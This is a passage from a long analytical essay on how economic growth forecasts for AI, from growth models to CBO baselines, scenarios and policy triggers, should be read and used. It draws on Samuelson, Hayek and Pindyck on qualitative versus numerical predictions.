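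620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75m) = 2,452,

so m is about 2.7. Three quarters of that $2,452 billion is money that companies had still to spend or had only planned to spend.

This jump alone adds 5% to GDP by 2030, far more than Acemoglu's estimate. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. The cumulative gain is 5% with no further jumps (25% probability), 20% with one (50%) and 58% with two (25%). They call the two-jump case "singularity", although output stays finite. They chose the 50% chance to express the greatest uncertainty, with industry forecasts in mind, and did not derive it from investment data. With a 20% chance each year, the probabilities of none, one or two further jumps would be 64%, 32% and 4%.

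For the years after 2030, they use share prices. Annual dividends are about 1% of the value of large American companies. If investors require a return of 8%, dividends must grow by 7% a year, which in the model requires a 4% chance of another jump each year. This calculation attributes all of the growth to AI. If two of the seven percentage points would have happened without AI, the chance falls to 3%.

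Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, like the fiber-optic cables of the late 1990s, or that each company may be investing as if it will win the whole market, which all five cannot do. When they calculate the jump for each company separately, it ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Installed capital would be lower if some of the companies failed. They present the result as conditional on the companies not destroying value overall.

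Their model also shows why bond yields might not signal the boom. Even when AI makes up the whole economy and long-run growth averages about 7%, the risk-free rate rises by only half a percentage point, because the jumps are uncertain and cautious people save against the chance that none comes. With much less cautious investors it rises by nearly 2 points, and with much more cautious ones by less than 0.1. The rate moves in the direction Chow and colleagues predict, but the size of the rise depends on investors' caution, which economists cannot measure well.

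### A forecast with a deadline

Few of these probabilities will ever be tested, since a 10% chance by 2100 is compatible with almost anything that happens before then. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes forecasts that can be tested much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all of the contributors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

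The second forecast's deadline is in thirteen months. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Erdil gives a similar event about a 20% chance before 2029, which implies a chance of at most about 20% by the earlier deadline.

| Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
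| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

A single outcome would not prove anyone right. A reader who now trusts the 65% forecaster and the 20% forecaster equally should shift to about 76 to 24 in favor of the first if the event happens, and 70 to 30 in favor of the second if it doesn't. The 35% forecaster would lose almost no credibility if it doesn't happen. Scoring the forecasts also requires an agreed judge of what counts as "virtually all tasks" and as a deliberate slowdown, and it has to include the forecasts from before November as well as the revised ones.

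The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI can do, so its success would not by itself confirm a growth model. It would, however, meet the condition in the economists' rapid scenario two or three years early, and their conditional forecast could then be tested. Under that scenario, the economists expect growth to average 3.3% over 2025–29. If growth was about 2.4% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 3.9% over 2027–29 to match their forecast.

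## What governments and other institutions do with each output

Budget offices have to publish a growth forecast every year, and lawmakers use it to work out how much they can spend, tax and borrow. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does this for the US Congress. In its January outlook, the CBO says it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes (Congressional Budget Office, 2026).

### A tenth of a point

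The CBO first included an AI adjustment in its baseline in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. AEI reports that the adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036. Output in the baseline is 1% higher by 2036 than it would be without AI, according to Fortune (2026). This gain is about what Acemoglu's method gives for labor productivity.

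Growth does not speed up as a result, because the workforce is growing more slowly. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel 2026), the CBO director's March testimony to a Senate subcommittee, projects that GDP will grow by 2.2% in 2026 and by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Trend growth in output per worker rises from 1.3% a year in 2008–2025 to 1.6% in 2026–2030, then falls to 1.4%. So the CBO expects productivity growth to weaken in the early 2030s, when Arnon's estimate of AI's contribution peaks.

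CSIS thinks even this adjustment is premature. It attributes the recent rise in productivity mostly to firms letting go of workers they had kept on since 2020 and 2021, and warns against counting unproven gains in revenue projections. But the sum at stake is small compared with projected deficits. If the government collects 17.8% of GDP, as the CBO projects for 2036, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year brings in about $0.4 trillion over ten years, while the CBO expects deficits of $24.4 trillion over the same period.

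The uncertainty the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reports is far larger than its AI adjustment. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) gives roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 falls between 0.5% and 3.9%. For average nominal growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, the range is 2.7% to 5.1%.

That long-run range already allows for the economists' rapid AI scenario. They expected real growth of 3.3% in that scenario, or about 5.4% in nominal terms with 2% inflation, which is just above the top of the range. A two-thirds range leaves roughly a one-in-six chance of a result above it, close to the 14% probability the economists gave the scenario. Growth of 20% a year is far above any range of this kind.

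### Scenarios that become forecasts

Anton Korinek has long argued that policymakers should plan for several futures at once. His 2023 article in the IMF's magazine, *Scenario planning for an A(G)I future*, describes three, in which AI stays an ordinary technology, matches people at all cognitive work within twenty years, or does so within five. He thinks experts disagree too much for a government to plan for only one.

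The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) own scenarios are much closer together. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (April 2026) presents four, all of which increase deficits. The largest increase is $379 billion over ten years, or 1.6% of the projected total. Because the CBO considers each change separately, the scenarios are comparative statics. They show lawmakers how sensitive the budget is to a small forecasting error, but they do not describe a different kind of economy.

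Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, has worked with Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner on something closer to Korinek's proposal. Their 2026 working paper models the federal budget under four AI scenarios, from broad productivity gains to major and permanent job losses. Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI will do to taxes and spending.

A government that looks at scenarios may pick the one it likes. The CBO had published an upbeat AI scenario by August 2025, and The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reported that the White House economic team believed in it. The team expected AI and deregulation to bring higher growth, lower inflation and falling debt. The administration now assumes growth of 3% a year. Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) describes AI as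 a significant part of the reason, though the administration also counts on tariffs and lower interest rates. On these assumptions, the deficit halves over ten years instead of doubling.

If AI alone accounted for the gap between 3% growth and the CBO's 1.8%, it would have to add about 1.3 points a year in total. That is thirteen times the CBO's estimate of AI's contribution and about the top of Aghion and Bunel's range. It is not impossible, but a government that budgets on it is using an optimistic case as its central forecast.

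### Dates that nobody forecast

Researchers do something similar when they need growth figures for other work. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is likely to harm people and the environment if companies develop it in an economy organized around growth. To show how widely expectations differ, they drew five paths for world GDP per person up to 2050, each based on a growth rate or a remark in an earlier work. The last column of the table is calculated from their rules and compares output per person in 2050 with what it would be on its long-run trend of 2.07% growth a year.

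| Source | Original claim | What O'Neill and colleagues added | 2050 output relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | Growth of 30% or more could come by the end of the decade | 15% in 2027, then 30% every year from 2028 | About 290 times |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year after full automation, which takes 20 years | A steady climb from 2026 to 2045 | About 9 times |
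| Goldman Sachs | 7% more output over ten years | A start in 2026 and a return to trend after 2035 | 1.07 times |
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% more American GDP over ten years | The whole world, with the boost continuing after 2035 | 1.03 times |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Growth stays at 5%, then everyone dies within seconds | Korinek and Suh's path until 2030, then zero in 2031 | Zero |

These additions change the results. Starting Aschenbrenner's 30% growth two years later, but still by the end of the decade, lowers 2050 output by 38%. Extending Acemoglu's ten-year gain through the 2040s more than doubles it, although he made no estimate for that decade. Yudkowsky's remark did not include a date.

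O'Neill and colleagues explain these choices in their supplementary notes and call the paths scenarios. Readers of the notes would not be misled, but people tend to copy a chart without them. The paper's argument depends only on the general claim that much faster growth would strain the environment and that better efficiency would probably not make up for it.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) link growth figures to warming in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They add an AI sector to DICE, Nordhaus's climate model, in which output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. Without AI, output per person grows by 1.8% a year in 2100, and the world has warmed by 3.4°C if climate policy stays weak. If AI resembles earlier computer technology, growth is 2.1% and warming is 0.1°C higher. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth is 4.1% and warming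 is 0.8°C higher.

The low case starts from a productivity gain of 0.265% over a decade, or less than 0.03 points a year, which is half of one of Acemoglu's estimates. By 2100, extra growth reaches 0.3 points a year, because AI in the model keeps raising productivity and attracts more investment. The model thus adds eighty years of feedback to an estimate that covers ten years and leaves feedback out.

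Ye and colleagues write that the resulting gains, 4% of output by mid-century and 14% by 2100, match existing estimates, but gains reach 4% sooner in the works they cite. Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF estimate a gain in world output of up to 4% within a decade, and an early draft by Jones and Tonetti gives a gain of 4% by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, the gain reaches 19% by 2060.

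Direct evidence for the high case is scarce, so it is based on how much growth rose in three past industrial revolutions. The multiples are 2.5, 2.24 and 2.08, and multiplying 1.8% by their average gives 4.1%. The last of the three is the digital revolution after 1970, so computer technology is the model both for AI that changes little and for AI that more than doubles growth.

Ye and colleagues call this case an upper bound, but Moll and Imas, who are fairly cautious economists, expect growth of 4–5% over the next 10 to 15 years, which would reach that bound in the 2030s. A climate official therefore could not safely treat 0.8°C as the worst that AI could do. The study's uncertainty bands do not solve this problem, because the 2,000 simulations behind them vary three assumptions about emissions and adaptation but not the growth path, which Ye and colleagues find matters more.

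The direction is more reliable, since warming rises in both cases if climate policy stays weak. To prevent that, AI would have to cut emissions per unit of output by about 28% in the low-growth case and 90% in the high-growth case. A government could therefore tighten its carbon policy without believing either growth rate.

### Acting on a direction

People who disagree about numbers can still support the same policy if they agree on the direction of change. More than 200 economists and technology leaders signed a statement called *We Must Act Now* in July 2026, and signing a call of that kind doesn't require a growth forecast for 2030.

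The predicted direction of an effect can mislead too, as the dispute over interest rates shows. The Trump administration argued that productivity gains from AI justify lower rates, and Kevin Warsh, then its nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, adopted the argument. Lawder and Cowan reported that the CBO's small figure for AI weakened it. The CBO also disagrees about the direction, giving faster productivity growth as one reason why rates will stay above their average for the past decade.

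AI could push interest rates down or up. If workers produce more, companies' costs rise more slowly, which holds down inflation and gives a central bank room to cut. But expected growth pushes rates up, as in the equation that Chow and colleagues use, and so does the investment that companies want to make. The downward effect may dominate for a year or two and the upward effect for decades. Bond yields fell around the releases of new AI models. A central bank that cut rates because of AI would be assuming that the overall effect is downward, which economists have not settled.

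The effect on the federal budget looks simpler, since faster growth raises tax revenue. A working paper from Brookings finds that the growth rate affects projected deficits far more than any other variable. It also lists five ways in which AI could cancel part of the gain:

- people live longer and draw pensions for more years;
- displaced workers need income support;
- income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less;
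- interest rates rise;
- an arms race in AI raises defense spending.

Most of these would grow with AI's effect on the economy, so the sign is more reliable for a modest boost, in which most people keep their jobs, than for a large boost, which would do the most to reduce the debt.

### Rules that wait for a condition

An institution that does not know which growth regime is coming can decide in advance how it will respond to signs of each one. In the United States, for example, people who have used up their unemployment benefits can get extra weeks when unemployment in their state passes a set level. Lawmakers agreed on this rule beforehand, and anyone can check the statistic that triggers it.

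Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current models do.

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

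A doubling of speed does not show that progress will keep accelerating, and the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues was still below their threshold for that. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem because it concerns the speed of progress, whatever the growth regime. It is more practical than a rule about r or ε because a company can measure its speed long before anyone can tell whether r is above 1.

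If research is accelerating, a rule that requires proof takes effect late, perhaps after the models it was meant for already exist. Including expected progress can reduce this delay, but outsiders cannot check an expectation. They can't fully check the observations either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Unlike a state's unemployment rate, this threshold depends on the judgment of the company it constrains.

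### One growth number for three futures

Suppose a budget office has to publish a single growth rate for the next ten years and is considering three outcomes. Growth may stay at the CBO's 1.8%. It may average 3.3%, as in the economists' rapid scenario (a 14% chance). Or the economy may enter a new regime and grow by 20% a year (a small chance, set here at 2% purely for illustration).

The last column of the table shows federal debt in 2036 if dollar spending and revenue as a share of GDP match the CBO's projections. It excludes savings on interest.

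| Outcome | Probability | Growth a year | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Federal debt in 2036, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 84% | 1.8% | 1.20 | 120% |
| Rapid AI | 14% | 3.3% | 1.38 | 92% |
| New regime | 2% | 20% | 6.19 | None left |

The office could defend at least three answers. The median growth rate is 1.8% and the average is 2.4%. Average output after ten years is 1.32 times today's, which corresponds to growth of 2.8% a year. None of the three outcomes has growth of 2.4% or 2.8%.

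Most of the gap between the median and the averages comes from the outcome that the office knows least about. Without it, the average growth rate would be 2.0%. If its probability were 4% instead of 2%, average output would correspond to growth of 3.6% a year, and no data could show which probability is right. The median would be 1.8% in either case. It would not move until the combined probability of the two faster outcomes passed 50%, so it gives no early warning.

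The median is the better choice for the budget itself. Congress compares the costs of bills against a common baseline, which has to be neutral. A budget built on 2.4% growth would show debt at about 109% of GDP in 2036. In 84 of 100 cases, debt would instead be 120%, and Congress would already have spent the difference. If growth is faster than expected, a later Congress can cut taxes or spend more.

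Some deadlines also arrive too early for AI to change them. According to AEI, Social Security's retirement fund is on course to run out of reserves in 2032. Even if the rapid outcome began in 2027, output would be only about 9% higher by then, and for most of that time nobody would have known it had begun.

Scenarios are more useful for deciding how to raise money. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue in the CBO's projections for 2036. In the models where machines replace workers throughout production, labor's share of income falls toward zero, so a government that kept its present taxes would lose most of that third even as output grew explosively. "None left" in the table assumes that the government still collects the same share of GDP, which would require a different tax system in that outcome. An average growth rate of 2.4% does not show this problem. A tax that works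 tolerably in all three outcomes, such as one that treats income from wages and capital more alike, may be worth having even if it is not the best one for ordinary growth.

Other measures, such as large cash payments to everyone who has lost their income, make sense only in the new regime. They are too expensive to adopt for a 2% chance of that regime, but they could take years to design. Congress could pass the law now and include a trigger to start the payments.

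Choosing the statistic that triggers the payments is difficult. A trigger set at 4% growth in a single year would go off by accident about one year in six, judging by the CBO's range for 2026. A 6% trigger would have gone off or come very close in 2021, when the American economy was recovering from the pandemic. Requiring two such years in a row would have prevented that, but it would delay the payments by a year even if the economy were growing by 20%. Capital's share of income would not be a safe trigger on its own, because it can rise for decades without a growth explosion, as in the simulations of Aghion and colleagues. It might still help distinguish machines taking over work from an ordinary recovery, in which people return to work.

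Measures of AI's role in research would change earlier than any of these, but companies hold the data and choose what to publish. If a trigger used measures of AI's role, a public body would need the right to inspect the data. In the UK, that could be the AI Economics Institute.

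## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Baselines, scenarios and triggers all draw on a small set of models and forecasts, which differ in the inputs they need and in how well they have held up. In the "Inputs" column, inputs for the qualitative output come before the semicolon and inputs for the dated output come after it.

| Case | Qualitative output | Dated output | What the authors defend | Inputs | Has it moved? | Can anyone check it yet? |
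|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population growth accelerates | Infinite population in late 2026 | Both, as a warning | Sign of ε; ε and past population | Fixed in 1960 | Yes, both failed |
| Aghion and colleagues | A condition for each growth regime | None | The conditions | σ, r, share of tasks automated; none | Proof corrected, condition unchanged | The algebra, but not the premises |
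| Trammell and Korinek | Automating all production raises growth | None | The direction | Machines can replace workers everywhere; none | Firmer on production since 2023, weaker on research | Not before heavy automation |
| Nordhaus | Seven signs of a coming singularity | Two trends reach 80%, around 2100 or later | The tests | σ above 1; straight-line trends | Same verdict with data to 2025 | Yes, mostly negative |
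| GATE | Growth accelerates well before full automation | 23% growth in 2027 | The qualitative output | σ, AI able to do every task; also computing power, costs, investment | One setting shifts it to 2028 | Investment, which was over fifty times too high |
| Jones and Tonetti | Weak links slow the acceleration | 13% growth in 2040 in the fast case | Two cases, as extremes | σ below 1; speed of automation, starting year | 9.6% in March, 13% in May | Fast case wrong about its first years |
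| Davidson and colleagues | Hyperbolic growth above 13% automation | Singularity within six years | The threshold | σ of 1, returns to research; also starting growth rates | 13% to 28%, depending on chip research | No, nobody measures the automated share |
| Acemoglu | AI adds little to productivity | At most 0.66% more TFP by about 2034 | The number | None separate; four measured shares and savings | 0.71% in the first draft | In about five years, if it is far too low |
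| Economists in the survey | Rapid AI adds about a point to growth | 3.3% a year in 2025–29, if AI is rapid | Both, as judgments | Judgment; judgment | Little change in a later panel | Only if the scenario happens |
| Chow and colleagues | Expected growth raises interest rates | None | The direction | How people save; none | Another economist's later model reverses it | Yields fell around AI releases |
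| AI Futures Project | None | 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts before 2028 | The probability | None; estimated speed-up at one lab | Earlier by more than a year | At the end of 2027 |

Events have contradicted three of the dated outputs: the 1960 doomsday, GATE's investment figure and the early years of Jones and Tonetti's fast case. They have also contradicted two of the qualitative outputs, since population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s and bond yields fell when the simplest theory predicted a rise. Most of the other qualitative outputs are still untested.

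### Signs that need sizes

The direction of a change is easy to derive when every force in a model pushes the same way. If machines can replace workers throughout production, extra machines raise output, and scarce land can weaken that effect but not reverse it, so a forecaster can predict that output will rise without knowing how scarce land is.

Wages are different because automation raises output but lowers labor's share of it. Suppose labor receives 60% of income today and the number of workers stays the same. Wages then fall only if labor's share drops below 30% when output doubles, or below 6% when output rises tenfold. So the direction of wages depends on which effect is larger, and the same is true of interest rates and the federal deficit, which AI also pushes both ways.

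In every case, forecasting a date requires parameter sizes and starting values, so two forecasters can agree completely on the condition for a growth regime and still disagree by decades about the date.

### What σ changes

Some conditions hold for any σ, such as the one for full automation of production in the model of Aghion and colleagues, but the 13% threshold assumes σ is 1. With a lower σ, automating a fixed share of tasks gives only a limited gain. The table shows this limit for production alone, assuming machines do 13% of the tasks in unlimited amounts and people move to the rest.

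| σ | Highest possible output (without automation = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 |
| 0.7 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 million |
| 1 | No limit |

For σ between 0.3 and 0.7, the range of most estimates, the gain is 22% to 59%. At 0.99 the economy also has a ceiling, but it would be too high to matter for centuries. The growth regime changes at exactly σ = 1, while the path over the next few decades changes smoothly with σ.

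The conditions that hold for any σ are harder to check in advance because they require machines to do everything. A threshold for partial automation is closer to something a statistician could measure, but when σ is below 1, the condition depends on how fast automation proceeds.

### Numbers that outlast their regime

In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, the projected mid-century gain barely changed between January and March, although their middle scenario went from a singularity to steady growth. Von Foerster's curve also stayed close to the actual population for decades after the growth regime it was based on had ended.

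A dated forecast is useful for a budget but nearly useless as evidence about the growth regime, because a correct forecast for 2060 would be consistent with all three of Jones and Tonetti's endings.

Near-term numbers can also be unsteady. Jones and Tonetti's fast case and the AI Futures Project's main date both changed greatly in a single revision. Steady numbers continue a slow rate measured over a long period, whereas unsteady ones depend on a speed the economy has not yet reached and a guess about when it will start.

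### Samuelson and the direction of change

Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) is a famous source of the idea that economics should aim to predict the signs of effects. In *How Foundations Came to Be*, Samuelson (1998) described its main theme as how one can predict "with qualitative certainty the direction of change" in how much of something a person chooses when its price rises.

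Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, his Nobel lecture, used the example of a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. If one of them becomes dearer, the firm buys less of it. The proof is short. Let R(v) be what the firm earns from v units of the input after paying for everything else. At price p it chooses v, and at a higher price p′ it chooses v′. Since each choice was the best at its own price,

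R(v) − pv ≥ R(v′) − pv′ and R(v′) − p′v′ ≥ R(v) − p′v.

Adding the two inequalities cancels R and leaves (p′ − p)(v′ − v) ≤ 0. The price went up, so the quantity can't have gone up. This holds for any R, as long as the firm maximizes profit.

The result implies that a fall in the price of AI will not lead a firm to use less of it. Samuelson also showed that the response is at least as large once the firm can adjust its other inputs, whether these complement the cheaper input or replace it. This fits the history of electric power, where the big gains came after managers rearranged their factories, but the theorem doesn't determine how long such changes take.

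Profit maximization does not determine whether cheaper AI makes a firm hire more people or fewer, but it does link that effect to how wages affect the firm's AI purchases. In Samuelson's example, if more expensive fertilizer makes a firm buy more caviar, then more expensive caviar must make it buy more fertilizer. In the same way, if higher wages make a firm buy more AI, cheaper AI will make it hire fewer people. An economist could therefore predict the effect on hiring before AI got cheaper, from how past wage changes affected AI purchases.

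These signs hold for one firm that takes prices as given. Samuelson himself gave a case where common sense fails, in which Irish peasants were so poor that higher potato prices forced them to give up other food and eat more potatoes. Growth models describe whole economies, where a price change makes some people richer and others poorer, and the effects feed back on each other.

Samuelson had a second way to find the sign of an effect when there is feedback, which he called the correspondence principle. The economist assumes that the system settles down after a disturbance and works out what that implies. For example, suppose x equals an outside push a plus feedback f·x, so that x = a/(1 − f). If the system settles down, f must be below 1, so a bigger push produces a bigger x. *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis* (Backhouse 2015) describes the principle as the most prominent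 addition *Foundations* made to the thesis it grew from.

Samuelson's method breaks down where growth modelers need it most. Jones and Tonetti's long-run formula, g = Φn/(1 − Φ), has the same form. With their March value of 0.95 for Φ, faster population growth n means faster growth in income per person. With their January value of 1.40, the formula turns 1% population growth into income growth of −3.5% a year, which is meaningless because that economy never settles to a steady growth rate. The method requires the modeler to assume that Φ is below 1, which is the point in question.

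Samuelson did not expect much from a model that specifies only whether each variable raises or lowers each other one. In such a model, the sign of an overall effect is certain only if every term in a long sum has the same sign, and with ten variables that all affect each other, the sum has over 3.6 million terms. According to Backhouse, he also thought that an economist who knew nothing about the shape of supply and demand would deserve to be mocked as "only a parrot taught to say 'supply and demand'".

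### Hayek and the ball game

Hayek (1974), in *The Pretence of Knowledge*, went further and argued that economists can often predict only patterns. Equations can describe the general character of a market even when nobody knows the values that go into them, but he thought it an illusion that the same equations could then be used to calculate those values. Prices depend on facts scattered among millions of people, and no observer can collect them all.

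He compared this to watching a ball game between well-matched players. A spectator who knew the state of every player's heart, lungs and attention could probably predict the result, but nobody can know all that. The spectator can, however, quickly work out which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth in 2030 is easier to predict than the long-run growth regime, because the possible regimes stay indistinguishable for decades. This is the reverse of Hayek's example, in which a spectator can recognize a game within minutes but can't predict the score.

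Hayek's explanation of why numerical predictions fail also fits only in part. He blamed the huge number of particular facts they require, while most of these growth models need a handful of parameters. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, identifies a problem that fits better. A theory may leave so much unspecified that even complete data would not produce a precise prediction. Jones and Tonetti's fast case has this problem, since no measurement of the past would supply its starting year.

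Hayek also complained that social scientists tend to treat as important whatever they happen to be able to measure. Acemoglu's use of the 23% figure from a study of computer vision is an example.

Hayek said he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to exact knowledge that is probably false, but a vague theory can be false too. His own theory blamed unemployment on distorted wages and prices. He based it on everyday facts that he thought few people would dispute, but many economists disagreed with his conclusion.

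### Climate models and the look of precision

Robert Pindyck, an MIT economist, argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that integrated assessment models, which join a climate model to an economic one, were "close to useless" for policy. Governments used these models to estimate the damage from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus got $11 or $12 a ton from one such model, while Nicholas Stern's review for the British government implied more than $200. Most of the gap came from the discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today. Pindyck added in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) that anyone who had settled on a discount rate hardly needed the model.

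Epoch AI also calls *GATE* an integrated assessment model, and some of the criticism of climate models readily applies to it. Climate modelers had evidence about small amounts of warming and made up a formula for large ones. Similarly, GATE's modelers had evidence about computers doing a small share of the world's work but had to assume how much computing power the rest would take, so their formula's result for 90% automation reflects that assumption.

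The feedback problem also applies to growth models, where it is worse. Pindyck explains that the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is λ0/(1 − f), where λ0 is the warming without feedback and f is the strength of the feedback. A small error in f matters more as f approaches 1. In one calibration he reports, f is about 0.8, and an error of 0.01 changes the multiplier 1/(1 − f) by about 0.24. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.95, the same error changes it by about 4, which is 4 percentage points of annual growth if the population grows by 1% a year. The growth models also allow f to exceed 1, which the climate formula does not, and the economy then enters another regime.

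Modelers often respond by running the model thousands of times with different inputs. Pindyck objects that nobody knows the right probabilities for the inputs, or the right equations. He had earlier compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same average and variance, and found they implied very different values for preventing that warming. He concludes that such simulations teach us nothing.

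That is too strong for AI research. Tadepalli's simulations did not settle the main question, but they identified the input most worth measuring better. That finding holds only if Tadepalli's equations are about right, and Pindyck's objection still applies to that assumption.

The growth models have an advantage over the climate models. The returns to research and the amount of computing power that research needs are facts about the world, whereas people disagree about the discount rate in climate models partly for ethical reasons, so no experiment could settle it.

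The cases also differ in how honest the modelers are about their models' limits. Pindyck accused climate modelers of overselling, while Potlogea and Ho call their own conclusions "qualitative updates". Such warnings tend to get lost when others present the work, though. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* introduced GATE to its listeners with the 23% figure, which it called "the headline grabber".

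Hayek and Pindyck both cite as a cautionary example *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a computer model to argue that the world economy was heading for collapse. Hayek complained that newspapers gave it enormous publicity and ignored the experts' criticism. Pindyck objected that as a resource runs low, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Over the 40 years after the report, the real prices of most resources fell.

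On this account, the report got the direction wrong, so it would have been wrong even without dates. Like von Foerster's equation, the model lacked a mechanism that turned out to matter. This is a good reason to trust a qualitative result less when it comes from one model, and more when it still holds in models that add what the first one left out. Trammell and Korinek's finding about full automation has held both when resources are scarce and when saving is lower.

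Pindyck does recommend a quantitative estimate, however. He would ask experts for plausible catastrophes and their probabilities, and put them into a model that anyone can follow. His example has a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP, a 10% chance of losing 30%, and a 5% chance of losing 50%, for an expected loss of 7.5% of GDP. Doubling the last probability raises the expected loss to 10%, and no data could show which probability is right. The method still relies on guesswork, but readers can see the guess in one line and change it.

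### Can anyone refute a model without numbers?

If a modeler won't stand behind any of a model's numbers, the model may be impossible to refute. World economic growth of 3% in 2027 would not contradict any forecast Epoch AI has made. If growth is still 3% in 2045, a defender of the model can say that AI has not automated enough tasks yet.

In *Samuelsonian Economics*, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (2002) argues that economics has had this problem since Samuelson. She says a science has to ask how large an effect is, but economists keep asking whether it exists. In her view, they can prove that it exists under one set of assumptions and that it doesn't under another, and go on like this forever without learning anything about the world. She singles out growth theory, most of which she calls "drivel". She praises Solow for measuring technological change in 1957 and blames him for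 turning to growth theory afterwards. But his best-known growth model appeared in 1956, and his 1957 measurement also relied on a theory of how capital and labor produce output.

Much of McCloskey's criticism is still right. A proof that growth is hyperbolic has little practical meaning if ε is so small that the acceleration takes centuries. Her criticism also applies to results that flip when someone changes an assumption, such as the effect of automated research on long-run growth. But going through the possible assumptions can be useful, because that is how Trammell and Korinek found out which results flip and which don't.

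Data can also contradict qualitative predictions, especially when several are tested together. *A New Approach to Model Verification, Falsification and Selection* (Buck and Lady, 2015) shows that a theory that specifies only signs always rules out some patterns of signs in the data, even if it doesn't predict any individual sign. With two variables there are 16 possible patterns, and any such theory allows only one or two of them. For three variables with all influences positive, Buck and Lady found that the theory allows 102 of 512 patterns. If every pattern were equally likely, a wrong theory would survive the test about one time in five.

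Nordhaus's seven tests should all come out positive in an economy well into his accelerating regime. That is only one of the 128 possible patterns of positive and negative results. In the data, two tests were positive, four were negative and one was ambiguous, which is good evidence that the American economy had not entered the regime.

Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are falsifiable. He said his theory of unemployment would be refuted if wages rose generally, with a constant money supply, and unemployment did not follow. But he accepted that pattern predictions are easier to save from refutation than precise ones. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to his 1964 essay, describes a "hard choice" between insight into complex systems and a strict demand for falsifiable theories.

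Growth modelers could name such results too. With every optional brake switched on, GATE still gives growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. If the share of tasks AI can do rose from 10% to 40% about as quickly as in the simulation and growth were still 3%, both the number and the qualitative claim would be wrong. The speed matters because slow automation is compatible with ordinary growth. The test would be hard to run in practice because no statistical office counts the tasks that AI can do.

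### What a planner can do with a condition

A finance ministry might reasonably reply that it can't budget for "growth accelerates if r exceeds 1". Such a condition comes without a probability, so the ministry can't compare the cost of preparing with the benefit.

Economic analysis can sometimes be useful without a probability. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) point out that it can serve simply as criticism. Their example is an official who forecasts the revenue from a new tax by multiplying the rate by the quantity that people buy now. An economist may not know how far sales will fall, but can see that the forecast is wrong. A budget office would make a similar mistake if it expected payroll taxes to grow as fast as an AI-driven economy, because income may move from wages to capital.

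The ministry needs a probability for most decisions, but a rough one is often enough. Suppose preparing for explosive growth costs C and avoids a loss of L if such growth comes. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above C/L. Combining the figures in Davidson's 2021 report with other estimates of when AI will arrive gives probabilities from 5% to 35%. Anywhere in that range, a law that costs a hundredth of the loss it avoids is worth passing, and one that costs half of the loss is not. The ministry has to decide which estimate to believe only if the ratio falls within the range, as it does for a law that costs a fifth of the loss.

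This defense has a weakness, because L is also unknown. The models do not give the output of an economy that grows by 20% a year, or the harm from being unprepared for it. The comparison works best for cheap measures, where L could be off by a factor of ten without changing the decision.

### A threshold is also a measurement

The most serious objection is that many "qualitative" outputs depend on numerical estimates. Algebra shows that growth is hyperbolic if r exceeds 1, but predicting that growth will be hyperbolic requires an estimate of r, which is subject to error.

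The objection is correct, but it matters less when the estimate is far from the threshold compared with how wrong the estimate could be.

| Claim | Estimate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
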